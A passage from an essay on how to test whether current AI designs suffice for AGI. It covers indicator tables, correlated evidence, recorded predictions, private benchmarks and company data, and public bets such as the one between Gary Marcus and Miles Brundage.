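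| Benefits of checkable training for other work | Large | Small | Unknown outside AI companies | Far more training on code does nothing for planning or negotiation | The same training greatly improves both |
| Research with compute held fixed | AI finds new methods | AI mostly adjusts known ones | 15% of a human technique's gain in one test | New models keep falling short of published techniques | AI invents a training technique that laboratories widely adopt |
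| Choosing research questions | AI's proposals improve with each model | People still have to choose | METR rates the latest test designs "borderline above the bar" | Experts still reject nearly all proposals in 2029 | Experts prefer AI's proposals without knowing their source |
| Physical skills | More robot data keep raising success in new places | Success in new places levels off | About 70% for simple handling of objects | Still about 70% after ten times as much robot data | A robot does an hour of housework in an unfamiliar home |

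The shop example comes from Wiblin, who says that AI-run businesses competing successfully with human managers would be strong evidence that AGI is close. The last row matters only if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

ARC-AGI-4 should provide one of the earliest results, in 2027. High first-day scores from models released before the test would be much better evidence that no method is missing than another perfect score six months later. A low first score would be weaker evidence that a method is missing, since models also scored low on ARC-AGI-3 at first but soon mastered it.

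A forecaster should not treat the rows as independent. Suppose she starts with even odds that current designs suffice, and three of these results appear, each twice as likely if they do suffice as if they don't. If the results are independent, her odds rise to eight to one, or 89%. If all three happened because one company found a better way for agents to keep notes, they are closer to one piece of evidence, which would raise her estimate only to 67%.

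The two sides also need to agree in advance on what counts as a current design. If a model learns on the job because researchers have given it a new kind of memory, one side could call this a small extension and the other the missing method. Both would then claim to have been right, even though AGI might now be much closer.

### Predictions on record

Writing predictions down beforehand prevents people from deciding afterward that they had expected whatever happened. The skeptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing. It also predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before, but still won't write clever prose or generate great business ideas. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the prediction about games is coming true early, but this does little to show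 which side is right, because a skeptic made the prediction. The predictions about prose and business ideas are a better test, but only if people agree beforehand on who will judge what is clever or great.

*Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions with a low end and a high end. One high-end target is for AI to turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as a named classic. By the middle of the year, both AI models that checked the predictions judged that this had clearly not happened. A low and a high target together can show whether progress was slower or faster than expected, whereas a single easy target can only show that it was slow.

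Recorded predictions can also expose errors in arguments that sound right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes people who expected scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, arguing that companies were training hard for it and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Scores reached only about 80%, which puzzled the reviewer, who found these arguments broadly correct.

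A forecaster can also record in advance how much an observation would change her mind. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), people can give the probability of AI-caused extinction both if an indicator event happens and if it doesn't. When the first indicator questions are resolved in 2030, anyone can check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. A similar record for AGI would make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result.

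### Private tests and company data

Sarma and colleagues want organizations outside the AI companies to keep test questions secret, replace them often and generate some only when a test begins. Developers can still train for a format they know, so a fairer test of unfamiliar tasks would use a new format, designed after they had finished the model.

Messy work needs a different kind of test, because a program can't grade it. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* reviews ten trials in which agents did long tasks in the real world, and announces a project to run such trials regularly. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* welcomes the project and urges test designers to accept outputs that are hard to grade. But it is hard to compare one year's models with the next using a few trials run in different circumstances. Repeating some tasks with the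 same instructions and judges would help show whether the gap between tidy and messy work is growing.

The best evidence about AI research is in companies' own records of code changes, experiments and productivity. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing these records with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium, because a company may help its competitors if it is the only one to disclose its figures. METR's assessment of Anthropic, though heavily redacted, was a step in this direction. A shared reporting format would at least let readers see whether two companies that report different speed-ups are measuring the same thing.

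### Bets between opponents

To make a bet, two people who disagree must settle on terms they both consider fair. The best-known bet on this subject is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI at the time. They agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

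The tasks are to:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
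- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide the bet between Marcus and Brundage. The judges may allow roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort per task, with some tailoring, but not ten entirely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware.

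At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The bet's odds reflect Brundage's confidence when he made it, but don't show how confident Marcus was.

Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because Marcus could win even if AGI had already arrived. An AI that did everything else on the list would still need to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery, and few skilled professionals ever do any of these.

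An earlier bet relied more on measurable milestones, which are easier to judge than the quality of a screenplay. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes an offer by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of events would happen by January 1, 2026. The list included scores above 80% on every subject of MMLU, scores above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a training run on $1 billion worth of computing hardware. AI has since gone far beyond competition mathematics, but we still don't know when AGI will arrive, so winning a bet like this is only modest evidence about timelines.

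A system with a new design could satisfy the terms of both bets, so neither is about the route. A bet on the route would have to name the design as well as the task. For example, the two sides could bet on whether, by the end of 2028, an agent built only with today's training methods will improve as much over six months in an office job as the people hired alongside it. Blind reviewers would grade the work from the first and last months, and the employer, not the AI's developer, would choose the job.
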